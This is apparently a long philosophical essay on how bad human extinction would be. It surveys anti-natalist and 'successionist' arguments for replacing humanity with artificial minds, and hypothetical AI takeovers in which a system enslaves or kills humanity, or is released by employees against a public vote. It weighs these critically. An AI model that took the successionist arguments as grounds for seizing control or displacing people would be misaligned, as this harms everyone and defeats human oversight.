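Mogensen also doubts whether humanity deserves this kind of loyalty. Cohen would conserve only what is valuable on the whole, and Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended. If human beings ran the abusive end, that would strengthen Nozick's point. Someone who agreed with him might mourn the victims but not the loss of the species.

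Parfit also thought that the highest human achievements in fields such as art and science would come in future centuries. Mogensen is less sure that this counts in favour of a long future. Adding more good work to a career doesn't obviously make it greater, and he suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's might have been greater if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. If later generations would settle into comfortable mediocrity, humanity might do better to stop at its peak. For someone who cares only about excellence, a well-timed agreed end might then be no loss, though an abusive end would be a poor way to stop at a peak.

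Toby Ord argues that humanity has cosmic significance because humans may be the only beings in the universe who can choose between right and wrong. Hans Jonas based a duty to preserve humanity on a similar thought. If this ability is all that matters, how bad our end would be depends on whether our successors have it. A superintelligence that enslaved and killed us and deserved blame for it would be a moral agent, so moral agency would survive. If it was no more to blame than an asteroid, moral agency would be gone. But it would be very odd to take comfort in our killers being guilty, so people who find this argument attractive presumably want the universe to contain beings who use their moral agency well.

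### Whether slavery becomes a rounding error

A defender of the total view can reply that one part in 45,000 is still a great deal of harm. By the same count, a war that killed 70 million people, roughly the toll of the Second World War, forty years early would take away 2.8 billion life-years. The abusive end does 400 times as much harm to the people alive at the time. If nothing else differs, the abusive end is worse than the agreed one on the total view.

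The view runs into trouble when the options also differ in the chance that humanity survives. Suppose humanity is about to die out by agreement, and someone offers us a gamble with a 1 in 40,000 chance that humanity will survive for Sagan's ten million years. Otherwise, we get the abusive end. The chance of survival has an expected value of 1.25 × 10¹² life-years, slightly more than the loss from the abuse. Anyone who maximises expected wellbeing on the total view should therefore accept the gamble, although it is almost certain to lead to ten years of worldwide slavery.

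One could keep the total view and reject the gamble, because the total view only ranks outcomes, and how to treat risk is a separate question. Mogensen discusses Lara Buchak's view that we should be very cautious when we take risks for other people. On her theory, we value a gamble by starting from its worst outcome and adding the possible improvement multiplied by r(p), a function of the improvement's probability p. If r(p) = p², a 1 in 40,000 chance counts as 1 in 1.6 billion, and the gamble looks terrible. But humanity's continued existence is also a gamble, since the future might go horribly. Richard Pettigrew has argued from a version of Buchak's principle that people who care only about how good outcomes are should prefer extinction. Mogensen rejects Buchak's argument for the principle, but anyone who rejects the slavery gamble out of caution still has to explain why the same caution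 doesn't lead to Pettigrew's conclusion.

Slavery that never ends is a harder case for the total view. If an AI system kept five billion people in servitude for ten million years, and their lives were barely worth living, the total view would rank this above the agreed end because the sum of their welfare would be positive. With enough slaves, it would also rank servitude above a free and happy future. This is a version of what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, Owen Clifton makes the related objection that losing a utopia seems terrible and losing a dystopia does not, even though the dystopia may contain more happiness. He considers whether the value of rational activity could explain the difference.

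Some variants of the total view have more plausible implications about endless servitude than others. On a critical-level theory, lives barely worth living make the world worse, so the agreed end is better than endless servitude. Mogensen also describes a lexical version, which compares outcomes first by higher goods, perhaps including autonomy, and uses lower pleasures only to break ties. It implies that no number of drab lives could outweigh a population with higher goods. But it still ranks any number of slightly pleasant, unfree lives above no lives at all, and so ranks endless servitude above the agreed end.

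Pluralists, who care about other things besides wellbeing, still face the problem if total wellbeing is one of their values and has no upper limit, because the 5 × 10¹⁶ lost life-years still far outweigh the abuse. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off, as prioritarians do, also makes little difference. Even if each year of slavery were as bad as losing 1,000 good years, the harm would be only about one part in 600 of the lost future.

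A pluralist can avoid this conclusion by capping how much extra lives can add. The average view has this effect because it ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. The harm of the abusive end averages roughly ten life-years per person across the 117 billion or so people who have ever lived. Suppose these people have averaged 30 good years and future people would average 100. The agreed end would keep the average at 30 when it could have been close to 100, and the abusive end would lower it to about 20. The manner of the end would then account for about an eighth of the abusive end's total loss.

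Few philosophers accept the average view, partly because of another of Parfit's examples. In it, tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing and truthfully promise that any children these people have will suffer slightly less. The average view implies that it would be better to have the children. Variable-value theories count extra people almost fully when the population is small and hardly at all when it is large, and Mogensen explains that in large populations they behave like the average view.

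Another response is that some acts, such as enslaving the world, are wrong whatever they achieve. This rules out the gamble without changing how the outcomes rank, and it leaves open whether later goods could ever make up for the abuse.

Some of the values that pluralists accept may count against survival. If every unequal pair of people makes the world worse, equality seems to favour fewer people. A world with one person at welfare level 10 and another at 20 has one unequal pair, while a world with one person at 10 and 999 at 20 has 999. But the larger world also has 498,501 equal pairs, where the smaller has none, so someone who thinks that equality is positively good can prefer it. Mogensen suspects that justice is less favourable to survival, because it may be nothing more than the absence of injustice, and every additional century will bring new injustices.

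### Whether wellbeing is enough

Fanciullo thinks the wellbeing of future people alone explains why extinction would be bad. He argues against "additional value" views, and he counts those of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard among them. He has in mind an extinction much like the agreed end, in which a last generation lives out its life and nobody follows.

He begins with a future in which everyone is miserable for as long as humanity lasts. Both sides should prefer extinction to this. He then imagines a future in which every life is barely not worth living and another in which every life is barely worth living. He assumes that both sides will rank the slightly bad future below extinction and the slightly good one above it. Now turn the slightly good lives into slightly bad ones, one at a time. At some point the future stops being better than extinction. If only wellbeing matters,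 this happens when the total reaches zero. Fanciullo argues that additional value views have no good answer:

- They could say that the future stops being better as soon as the total falls below zero. But then humanity's special value makes a difference only when the total is exactly zero, so it is worth next to nothing.
- They could say that the special value outweighs some misery. Then there must be some number of bad lives at which it no longer does, and any particular number seems arbitrary.
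- They could say that the two kinds of value are too different to compare precisely, as Einstein's genius and Bach's may be. But there would still be a point at which the future became definitely worse than extinction, and the choice of that point would be just as arbitrary.

He admits that this doesn't prove the views false, because the line may fall somewhere definite even if nobody can find it. But he thinks it should make us suspicious of them.

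This difficulty is a weak ground for suspicion, since it arises whenever two different things matter. Nobody can say how many minutes of toothache it would be worth enduring to save a great painting, but few people conclude that the painting is worthless. Fanciullo's view looks tidy because he specifies in his example exactly which lives are worth living. To decide whether a real life is barely worth living or falls just short, we would have to weigh things like illness and friendship against each other, which is the kind of weighing he finds arbitrary.

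On his argument, how humanity ends would also matter less. Frick can give abuse real weight in his account of extinction because he doesn't treat each extra happy life as a gain. If he gave up the idea that humanity has final value and added up wellbeing instead, that weight would fall to one part in 45,000.

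## Views that favour humanity's end but forbid violent means

Fanciullo and Frick both think human extinction would normally be bad, though they disagree about why. Pro-extinctionists think it would be an improvement. Some of them want a world with no people and no successors, while others want artificial minds to take our place. The critic Adam Kirsch has written a book about two similar groups, radical environmentalists and transhumanists. According to The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, they agree on little except that humanity should come to an end.

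Most people in both groups also refuse to kill anyone to bring about humanity's end. It isn't obvious that they are entitled to refuse, given how much better they think the world would be without humans.

### Benatar and dying out

David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into existence. He starts from four claims:

1. Pain is bad when someone feels it.
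2. Pleasure is good when someone feels it.
3. It is good when pain doesn't occur, even if there is nobody who benefits.
4. It isn't bad when pleasure doesn't occur, unless somebody misses out on it.

A person who exists has some pain, which is bad, and some pleasure, which is good. If that person had never existed, the absence of pain would be good, and the absence of pleasure would not be bad. Never existing is therefore better in terms of pain and no worse in terms of pleasure. By this reasoning, even a wonderful life with a single pinprick of pain is worse for the person living it than never existing.

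The obvious objection to claims 3 and 4 is that if the absence of pain is good even when nobody enjoys it, the absence of pleasure should be bad even when nobody misses it. Benatar answers that the asymmetry is a value judgment, which we should accept because it explains other things we believe. We think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. We can regret, for a child's sake, having had a child who suffers, but we can't regret, for a child's sake, never having had one. We are sad about people who suffer in distant countries, but we don't mourn the happy people who could have lived on an uninhabited island.

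Narveson explains the first of these beliefs without claim 3. He asks only whose happiness an act raises or lowers, and he concludes that an empty universe is morally no better or worse than ours. Benatar needs the stronger claim that the absence of pain is positively good. The island example fits this claim poorly, because few people are glad that nobody on the island has a toothache. If we feel nothing about the absence of either toothaches or happiness there, the example supports Narveson.

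The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2022), in *Permissible moderate paths to human extinction*, quotes Benatar's conclusion that "it would be better if humans (and other species) became extinct". Benatar distinguishes "killing-extinction", in which something kills the members of a species until none are left, from "dying-extinction", in which they live out their lives and nobody replaces them. He thinks all the usual objections to killing would apply to humans who killed off their own species, since they would cut lives short and usually harm the people they killed.

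Benatar thinks that every birth is a harm, but he also argues that a life can be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting. Once people exist, they have an interest in continuing to live, which death frustrates. He therefore rules out killing everyone, even painlessly, but welcomes an agreed end to humanity. The distinction between killing and dying out doesn't depend on consent, though, so on its own it gives him no objection to a decline that people didn't choose.

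Hermann Vetter, whom Knutsson quotes from a 1968 colloquium, thought extinction by nuclear war would be a tremendous evil because of the way people would die. But if humanity vanished in a millionth of a second, he would consider it "the attainment of Nirvana". Vetter and Benatar both want a gentle end, but they disagree about painless killing because Vetter objects to suffering and Benatar objects to killing.

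Dying out can be painful too. If nobody had another child from tomorrow, everyone left in eighty years would be at least eighty. Benatar therefore considers a phased extinction, in which each generation is smaller than the one before, so that fewer people live through the worst of it. If each generation were a quarter the size of the last, a population of eight billion would be followed by two billion births, then 500 million, then 125 million, and about 2.7 billion in all. On his view, birth would harm all of these people, so phasing is justified only if it spares others from something much worse. If machines grow the food and nurse the old, as they presumably do in the agreed end, it is hard to see how he could justify any further births.

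The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement gives the same advice for a different reason. Its motto is "May we live long and die out", and it asks people to stop having children mainly for the sake of the rest of the biosphere, whereas Benatar wants other species to go extinct too. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) point out in *Human Extinction and AI* that humans are the only species that could stop a large meteorite from destroying all life on Earth. The ecological argument is therefore incomplete unless it identifies something that could protect the biosphere after humans are gone.

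### Working towards extinction by ordinary means

Knutsson asks what people may do if they believe that human extinction would be less bad than continued existence. He discusses ordinary political acts rather than killing, collective suicide, forced sterilisation, sabotage or replacement by new beings. For example, someone might argue that governments should spend less on space colonisation and more on preventing extreme violence, or that a new biotechnology would relieve enough illness to be worth a small risk of extinction.

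His argument begins with acts that hardly anyone objects to, such as publishing a book or advising a minister. He adds more dubious ones, such as strategic lobbying, and says only that if other people may do these things, people with his view may too. He finds no special reason why they may not. They can state their views openly, so they need not be infiltrators, and they need not be extremists, since a view isn't extreme merely because few people hold it. In an earlier piece, Knutsson (2021) ranked influencing policy as the most effective activity on a path to extinction, ahead of building up skills, organisations and money.

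These peaceful methods could still lead to a violent end. If campaigners persuaded governments to stop looking for asteroids and one then hit the Earth, people would burn and starve, and hardly any of them would have agreed to it. Knutsson can fairly reply that every budget trades one risk against another. He also says that the people he has in mind need not aim at extinction and may simply give it less weight. But even an official who gives no weight to the loss of future generations has reason to watch for asteroids, to protect the eight billion people alive now. Cutting the programme is easy to defend if the money would do more good for those people, but much harder if the official counts extinction itself as a reason for the cut.

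A few fringe writers whom Knutsson cites reject the ban on violent means. One website calls for activists to sabotage asteroid defences, and another argues for forced sterilisation.

### Shiller's argument for artificial successors

The fullest philosophical case for replacing humanity comes from Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He makes two assumptions.

The first is that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy mathematics. He sketches an argument for this but doesn't try to prove it. Engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do, and neurons seem to control everything we do. The right arrangement of artificial neurons should therefore behave as we do, and we would be under considerable pressure to accept that it also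 feels as we do.

His second assumption is that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits. Evolution shaped us to survive, not to be happy, which is why we age, want things we can't have, and are cruel to each other. Our creations could be wise, kind, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

He then relies on his Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that if we can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should, even if this changes who will exist. The last clause matters because almost any large policy affects who meets whom and which children are born. People living on a ruined planet can't complain that our policy made them worse off, because under a different policy they would never have been born.

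Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with one that most people already accept, which forbids us to benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations. Carrying on warming the planet for profit would violate it. He looks for a reason to accept this rule against harming the future while rejecting the rule about benefiting it, and he considers three:

- Harming might be something we do, while failing to benefit is something we merely allow. Shiller thinks this distinction is suspect in general.
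- Harm might be worse when we intend it. But neither principle says anything about intentions.
- We might have a duty not to lower wellbeing but no duty to raise it. This makes sense when the same people exist either way. When our choice decides who exists, there is nobody whose wellbeing goes down, so "don't lower it" can only mean "don't choose the future with less wellbeing". That is the same as telling us to choose the future with more.

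He adds that most big decisions both help and harm people in the far future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

With this in place, the main argument is short:

1. Human lives are much less good than lives could be.
2. We will be able to create artificial creatures whose lives are much better.
3. Land, energy and effort are limited, and they would support more good lives if we spent them on these creatures.
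4. Giving way to them would cost us comparatively little.
5. So, once we can do this, we should engineer our own extinction and let them have the resources.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He says it doesn't justify forcing the change on people against their wishes, and that nobody needs to commit suicide. People could have artificial children in place of natural ones, or each human generation could be much smaller than the last. He also leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, since a right to reproductive autonomy may allow people to have whatever kind of children they like. He claims only that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing for us to do".

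The fourth step is the most doubtful. If Scheffler is right that many of our activities would stop seeming worthwhile in an infertile world, the last humans would lose a great deal. Shiller answers that they would have the company of their artificial progeny as well as each other. This will comfort people who regard the machines as their children, but people who regard them as appliances would still lose a great deal, and in that case the principle no longer implies that we should go ahead.

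He considers three other objections. One is that imperfection makes life richer. He agrees that it may, but thinks it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. If some gambling problems or romantic failures make a life better, he argues, we can build them in.

Another objection is that we could improve ourselves instead of being replaced. Shiller expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing bodies that were never made to be repaired, and even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

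The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are. If people insist on natural diversity, he says, a large artificial population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to nature. This suggestion fits poorly with a footnote in which he finds it about equally plausible that we should replace all animal life because wild animals suffer so much.

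He also says that keeping a token number of humans in small communities would be in the spirit of his proposal. This is a large concession for someone arguing for extinction, because if a few villages would be almost no burden on the new world, his argument supports a much smaller human population but gives little reason to end it.

### Moravec, Sutton, Hanson and Faggella

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed artificial heirs before Shiller did. He called them our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and in *Robot* (1999) he urged us to give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. He thought we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement before we fade away. The comparison with ageing parents suggests a limit on how our heirs may replace us, since decent children don't hasten their parents' deaths. But Moravec presents the retirement only as likely, which is weaker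 than saying that the succession would be wrong without it.

Rich Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, says less about how humanity should end. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes him as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. Asked about AI causing human extinction, he said he thought it would be OK if we were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. This condition concerns the outcome. He advises people who object not to resist, but none of his remarks in the essay limits what others may do to them.

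The economist Robin Hanson thinks people fear AI because they mistake their descendants for rivals. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals and indulgent towards descendants, and that future AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of natural selection, he says, a descendant is any later thing that an earlier thing causes and that shares its tendencies. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants, and so, briefly, does a pebble that you kick into other pebbles. AIs are inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture, so Hanson thinks they are unusually worthy heirs, even without DNA.

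For Hanson, the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit more from us, most need our support, "least hurt other descendants", and are likely to spread widely. The third item is his limit on how the transition happens. Our biological children are also our descendants, so an AI that enslaved them would score badly on it. But the AI could still score well on the other three, and Hanson doesn't say that harming our children would disqualify it.

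Readers of the post raise a more basic objection. They argue that we love our children as particular people, not because they fall under a definition, so even if AIs technically count as descendants, that doesn't give us a reason to love them.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised a symposium in New York on what he calls a "worthy successor", which Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes as an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Faggella compared the capacity for experience and moral value to a flame, and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame further and create forms of value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? A worthy successor would have to be conscious, since an unconscious machine would let the flame go out, but the word "worthy" sets no condition on what happens to humanity.

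Some of the people there cared little about preserving humanity. A biologist told Vox's reporter that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on. Others hoped to keep some version of humanity going. Successionists agree about who should succeed humanity, but of these five, only Shiller expressly rules out force.

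### Successors as a fallback

Lavazza and Vilaça want humanity to have artificial successors but do not want humanity to end. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should try to preserve the species. They borrow an argument from Guy Kahane, who thinks a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to all the value there is. If nothing outside Earth has value, life here matters on a cosmic scale, and if it ended, there might be no value left in the universe.

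They therefore recommend preparing heirs, humanoid robots that learn our best qualities by imitation, in case a slow disaster such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses brings us close to extinction. Somebody would have to decide which qualities to pass on, and in an emergency there might be no time for everyone to agree, so the two philosophers suggest letting an algorithm choose. It is strange to leave people out of this decision, because a generation facing an extinction it did not choose would also have no say in its heirs.

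*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on Lavazza and Vilaça's paper, objects that the effort to create successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. Successors are least useful as insurance against a rogue superintelligence, which could seize the computers they need. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be able to stop it. But a friendly network that could do this could presumably save us as well. They also suggest that the rogue AI might be a tolerable successor, which the commentary finds unlikely.

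The commentary concedes that it could be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case. Having one need not weaken efforts to prevent that outcome, just as writing a will doesn't make people neglect their health. Treating humanity's end only as a fallback also avoids the question of whether force is permissible, since nobody who holds this view has a reason to bring that end about.

### Imposing the end on people who refuse

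Benatar and Shiller do have a reason to bring about humanity's end, so they need to explain why nobody should impose it. If artificial successors would do 20% better than humans over the ten-million-year future that Sagan imagined, the gain would be worth 10¹⁶ good years of life. Painlessly killing everyone alive would deprive them of about 3.2 × 10¹¹ years, less than a thirty-thousandth of that gain. Similarly, if Benatar is right that birth is always a harm, forcing eight billion people to stop having children would spare 500 trillion people that harm, or 62,500 for every person forced.

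In a less violent hypothetical case, somebody secretly makes everyone infertile without otherwise affecting their health. Nobody dies early, and humanity ends within about a century.

#### Rights

One answer is that people have rights against being killed or sterilised, and that no good outcome entitles anyone to violate them. This rules out both the killing and the secret infertility, and it fits what Shiller says about reproductive autonomy. But people who hold this view will probably never see the outcome they hope for, because a small minority can keep humanity going. If 1% of people insisted on having children, their population would grow from 80 million to eight billion in under 500 years at a growth rate of 1% a year.

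Shiller can accept a ban on violent means more easily than Benatar can. On Shiller's view, parents who insist on human children have children whose lives are worth living, and the only complaint is that something better could have existed. On Benatar's view, the parents harm their children by creating them. We normally think we may use some force to stop one person from seriously harming another, and parents have no right to mistreat a child. So Benatar has to explain why we may not use force to stop people from having children. He thinks the law should let people have children, partly because reasonable people disagree with him about whether birth is a harm. That is a good reason for a government not to act on his theory, but a weaker one for a convinced individual who could act alone and in secret.

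Many people also think that rights give way when enough is at stake, and would let someone break one person's arm to save a million lives. If so, sparing 62,500 people for each person forced might well be enough to override rights. A pro-extinctionist who relies on rights must therefore either hold that they are close to absolute or be much less sure that extinction would be a great improvement.

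#### The cost condition

Shiller could also answer that his principle does not support killing eight billion people. It applies only when the sacrifice required of us is comparatively small, and he infers that humans would have to be able to go extinct in relative comfort.

Whether Shiller's condition rules out killing depends on what "comparatively" means. If the loss to the present generation only has to be small compared with the benefit, almost anything we do to that generation counts as a small loss, because the benefit continues for millions of years. Shiller says that a perpetual utopia would give us a stronger reason to make the switch because its advantages would keep accruing. To exclude killing, he has to mean that the loss must be small by the standards of our own lives, however large the benefit. That is a sensible limit on what morality can demand of people, but it does not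 follow from concern for the future.

Even on this reading, the condition does not itself forbid violence. It specifies when we should make the change, but not what we should do when the losses would be large. The principle would not support a person who killed everyone for the sake of the successors, but that person would not violate it either. Shiller rules this out in a separate statement about force.

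The secret infertility is a harder test. It leaves everyone alive and healthy, and if people loved their artificial children, they might lose little more than in the voluntary version. It is wrong mainly because somebody else made the decision, and that is hard to capture with a condition about what people lose.

#### Who would use the force

The remaining answer is that we shouldn't trust anyone who is willing to impose humanity's end. A mistake about whether the successors are conscious would be permanent. Suppose their lives would be 20% better than ours if they were conscious and have no value if they weren't. Replacing humanity would then raise expected wellbeing only if the chance that they were conscious was above 83%, since 0.83 × 1.2 is about 1. That assumes humanity would otherwise survive. If we had only an even chance of surviving, the threshold would fall to about 42%.

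People who build AI also have motives to overestimate the chance that machines are our rightful heirs. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most of them know the argument that more powerful minds might escape our control, yet they work to create such minds. People don't like to see themselves as villains, and believing that the machines are our rightful heirs lets the builders see themselves as heroes.

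The same doubts apply to a peaceful replacement, but people can observe the first artificial generation and change their minds, which a violent replacement would prevent. Violence can also fail partway. If an attempt to kill everyone left 1% alive, those 80 million people would live in terrible conditions and could go on having children. The attempt would then have caused the suffering of a catastrophe without ending the births that Benatar wanted to prevent.

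This is a strong practical argument, and perhaps the one most likely to restrain a utilitarian. But it depends on whoever would use force being fallible. A superintelligence that knew far more than we do about consciousness and wellbeing might be reliable, and then the argument would not protect people from it. Anyone who thinks it would still be wrong for such a machine to sterilise us in secret is relying on rights.

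### Preferring our own kind

Nina Panickssery objects to replacement for a different reason in *Why I am not a successionist*. She prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She agrees that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. But she would not have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she doesn't think she needs a theory of value to say so.

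She would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with chimps who raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but they did not develop from the chimps. She also thinks that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor, a view close to Lavazza and Vilaça's.

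Shiller would reply that attachment to our own species is a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. Being innate doesn't justify a preference, since many people also have an innate urge to hurt those who oppose them, and we expect them to control it. But the comparison with racism is hasty, because racism is wrong mainly for how racists treat the people they look down on. Parents who save for their own child's education do nothing to other people's children. Similarly, people who prefer to have human descendants don't mistreat artificial creatures that nobody has made, though they could mistreat conscious machines that already existed.

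Partiality can also be used to argue in favour of AIs. Hanson appeals to our love of our descendants and says that AIs are among them. He and Panickssery both think we should favour our own, but they disagree about who counts. Her test is that each generation should come from the last and endorse what follows. This is closer to how people think about their families than Hanson's definition, which is so broad that it counts pebbles as descendants.

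Panickssery's objection is strongest when somebody imposes replacement on people who don't want it, and weaker when everyone agrees to it. If everyone came to prefer artificial children, nobody's attachment to humanity would be a reason against replacement. The argument would then support only an observer's regret that people had stopped caring about something she loves.

### Whether the successors would be conscious or good

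Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created artificial minds. He warns critics not to rely on this doubt alone, because it doesn't answer the moral question and might disappear if we understood consciousness better.

Lavazza and Vilaça are less strict. They want successors to be sentient or at least rational, and they allow that unconscious machines could preserve some of our value by handing down our knowledge and skills. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* tests this idea by asking whether you would want many extra years of life if you had to spend them like a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if you became a superb pianist. Few people would. The commentary also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, make endless progress in science and art with no conscious being to notice. It is hard to see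 much value in such a world.

On some theories, a world of unconscious machines would still have value. If wellbeing includes knowledge, achievement or satisfied desires, and these don't require experience, such machines could have it. A person might even survive as one of them, if survival consists in a chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires and these can also exist without experience. The commentary finds this coherent but unpersuasive. It concludes that the case for successors is much better if they are conscious, and that conscious successors might preserve much of what is valuable about us even if no human survived in them.

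Conscious successors could still be cruel. Shiller assumes that we can leave out our vices because they come from evolution. Designers need not copy traits such as jealousy, but they have human vices themselves and may want servants or soldiers more than morally good successors. A successionist can consistently answer that this is a reason to wait until we know how to make good successors, but then the argument doesn't support hurrying.

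### Utilitarian thinking inside AI companies

The AI Frontiers essay, published in September 2026, claims that this debate has already reached the people who build AI. It says many of them lean towards total utilitarianism, which counts every sentient being's wellbeing equally. If AIs could feel much more pleasure than humans from the same resources, they would be what philosophers call utility monsters, and the theory would require us to give them everything. The essay cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive.

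The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the influential people it discusses would endorse extinction. Some utilitarians would reserve a share of the world for humans. The essay describes a compromise by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans get the remaining 0.01%. This resembles Shiller's villages, and the human share is small enough that many successionists could accept it, though a strict maximiser might not. If humans produced almost no wellbeing from their share compared with what AIs could produce, then in a future of Sagan's size the reserve would lose about 5 × 10¹² good years, about sixteen times as many as the painless killing would take from the people alive.

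Risk is a more serious problem, according to the essay. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in charge, and some employees believe that this will deprive future AIs of an enormous amount of happiness. They might release a system that can take control, hoping that people will live comfortably under it. They would not intend to kill anyone, so a rule against violence might not seem to apply to them. But if there were a 1% chance that the system would kill everyone, they would be imposing an expected 80 million deaths on people who had voted against AI control. Pro-extinctionists who forbid killing therefore also need to say how much risk of killing they forbid.

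The evidence that such people are common is thin. Critch's percentages are one researcher's estimates. The essay also mentions shared houses and marriages, which tell us little about what anyone thinks of extinction. Some company leaders publicly reject the idea of replacing humanity. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a post from May in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says the company wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The article contrasts this with his 2017 blog post, which said humans could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, unless they merged with the machines.

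The essay recommends Eigenism, the view that we should care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, one commenter worries that this view would also excuse people who care less about the other sex or other races. Another objects that the essay treats impartiality as mistaken just because people dislike where it leads, and argues that slave owners would have disliked it too, since it required them to free their slaves.

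The second complaint is right that an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. But the slaves existed, and their owners lived comfortably at their expense, whereas people who refuse to make way for blissful machines that nobody has built are not taking anything from anyone. If the machines already existed and could suffer, the comparison with slavery would be much closer. People would then owe them decent treatment, but wouldn't necessarily have to give up the planet to them.

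## What enslavement and abuse add to the wrong

Slave owners wronged the people they owned, and nothing their societies achieved later has changed that. Many people would say the same about the abusive end. Suppose an AI system enslaved humanity for ten years and then filled the galaxy with happy minds. Someone would still have wronged eight billion people, whether we blame the system or the people who built it.

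This position concerns what may be done to people and leaves open how bad extinction is. Someone can hold it whether they think an empty world would be a terrible loss or would welcome one. But its defenders need to explain what makes slavery wrong. If slavery is bad only because it hurts people and shortens their lives, a count of pain and lost years already includes everything bad about it.

### What is wrong with slavery apart from the pain

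An incurable disease could give everyone exactly as much pain as the slaves feel in the abusive end, for the same ten years, and then kill them. The harm would be the same, but the slaves would have an extra complaint, because somebody did this to them.

The utilitarian R. M. Hare thought that misery was enough to explain why slavery is wrong. In a 1979 paper, he imagined an island where a humane government keeps slaves who live better than the free people on the next island. He conceded that a utilitarian might have to defend slavery there. But he thought real slavery would hardly ever be like this, because human beings with so much power over others nearly always abuse it.

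His answer relies on what human masters are like. An AI master might have no temper or taste for cruelty, and might keep its slaves healthy and amused because they work better that way. Anyone who still objects to enslavement needs a reason that applies even to a reliably kind master.

According to Philip Pettit's theory of domination, one person dominates another, roughly, if they can interfere in the other's choices whenever they like, without having to answer for it. A slave with a kind master may go years without a beating or even an order, but only as long as the master stays kind. The slave has to watch the master's mood and keep on his good side to do things that a free person can do without anyone's goodwill.

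A contributor to *Superintelligence 14*, part of an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, imagines genetically modifying some people to be cheerful slaves, and finds the idea morally unsavoury. These slaves would not suffer, and they might never want to leave. If creating them would still be wrong, suffering isn't the only thing wrong with slavery. The contributor asks why engineering a superintelligence to serve us would be any better, which is a fair question if the superintelligence has interests of its own.

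Pettit's account may condemn too much. A superintelligence that governed us gently could enslave us at any moment, so on his account it would dominate us even if it never did. Critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter think we should ask how likely interference is, and by that standard people under a very reliable AI might be freer than the citizens of any present state. Pettit can reply that they would still depend on its goodwill. Both sides have a point, because people can reasonably object to being in someone's power, but having that power used against them is far worse.

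The sociologist Orlando Patterson found that, besides their freedom, slaves usually lost any recognised claim on their parents and children, and any honour of their own. An AI system that moved workers to wherever it needed them could break up families in the same way without any malice.

Enslavement also violates Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means. We use nurses and bus drivers as means every day, but they have agreed to the work and can stop, whereas an enslaver gives no weight to a slave's own purposes. The philosopher Warren Quinn drew a related distinction between harming people because they are in the way and harming them to benefit from their presence. An AI that kills us because we might resist it would have been just as well off if we had never existed, whereas one that enslaves us gains from having us there. Quinn thought the second kind of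 harm was harder to justify. If he is right, the abusive end includes a kind of wrong, separate from the pain, that the painless killing may not.

The painless killing doesn't respect its victims either. Killing everyone without asking is as complete an exercise of arbitrary power as any could be. But slaves have to live under that power and know about it, and over the years it may make them servile or turn them against each other.

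### Whether a good future can make up for it

It can be sensible to go through a year of painful medical treatment to gain thirty healthy years, because the person who suffers also gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls objects that utilitarianism applies this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were parts of one person. In the abusive end, eight billion people suffer and die, and the benefits go to minds that don't yet exist.

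Robert Nozick made the same point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. When we sacrifice one person for others, we use that person and the others benefit. No larger being called "humanity" or "the universe" bears the pain and later enjoys the reward. A utilitarian can answer that the claim was only that there was more good than bad overall, not that the victims were compensated. Rawls and Nozick would say this does not justify the harm to the people who suffered it.

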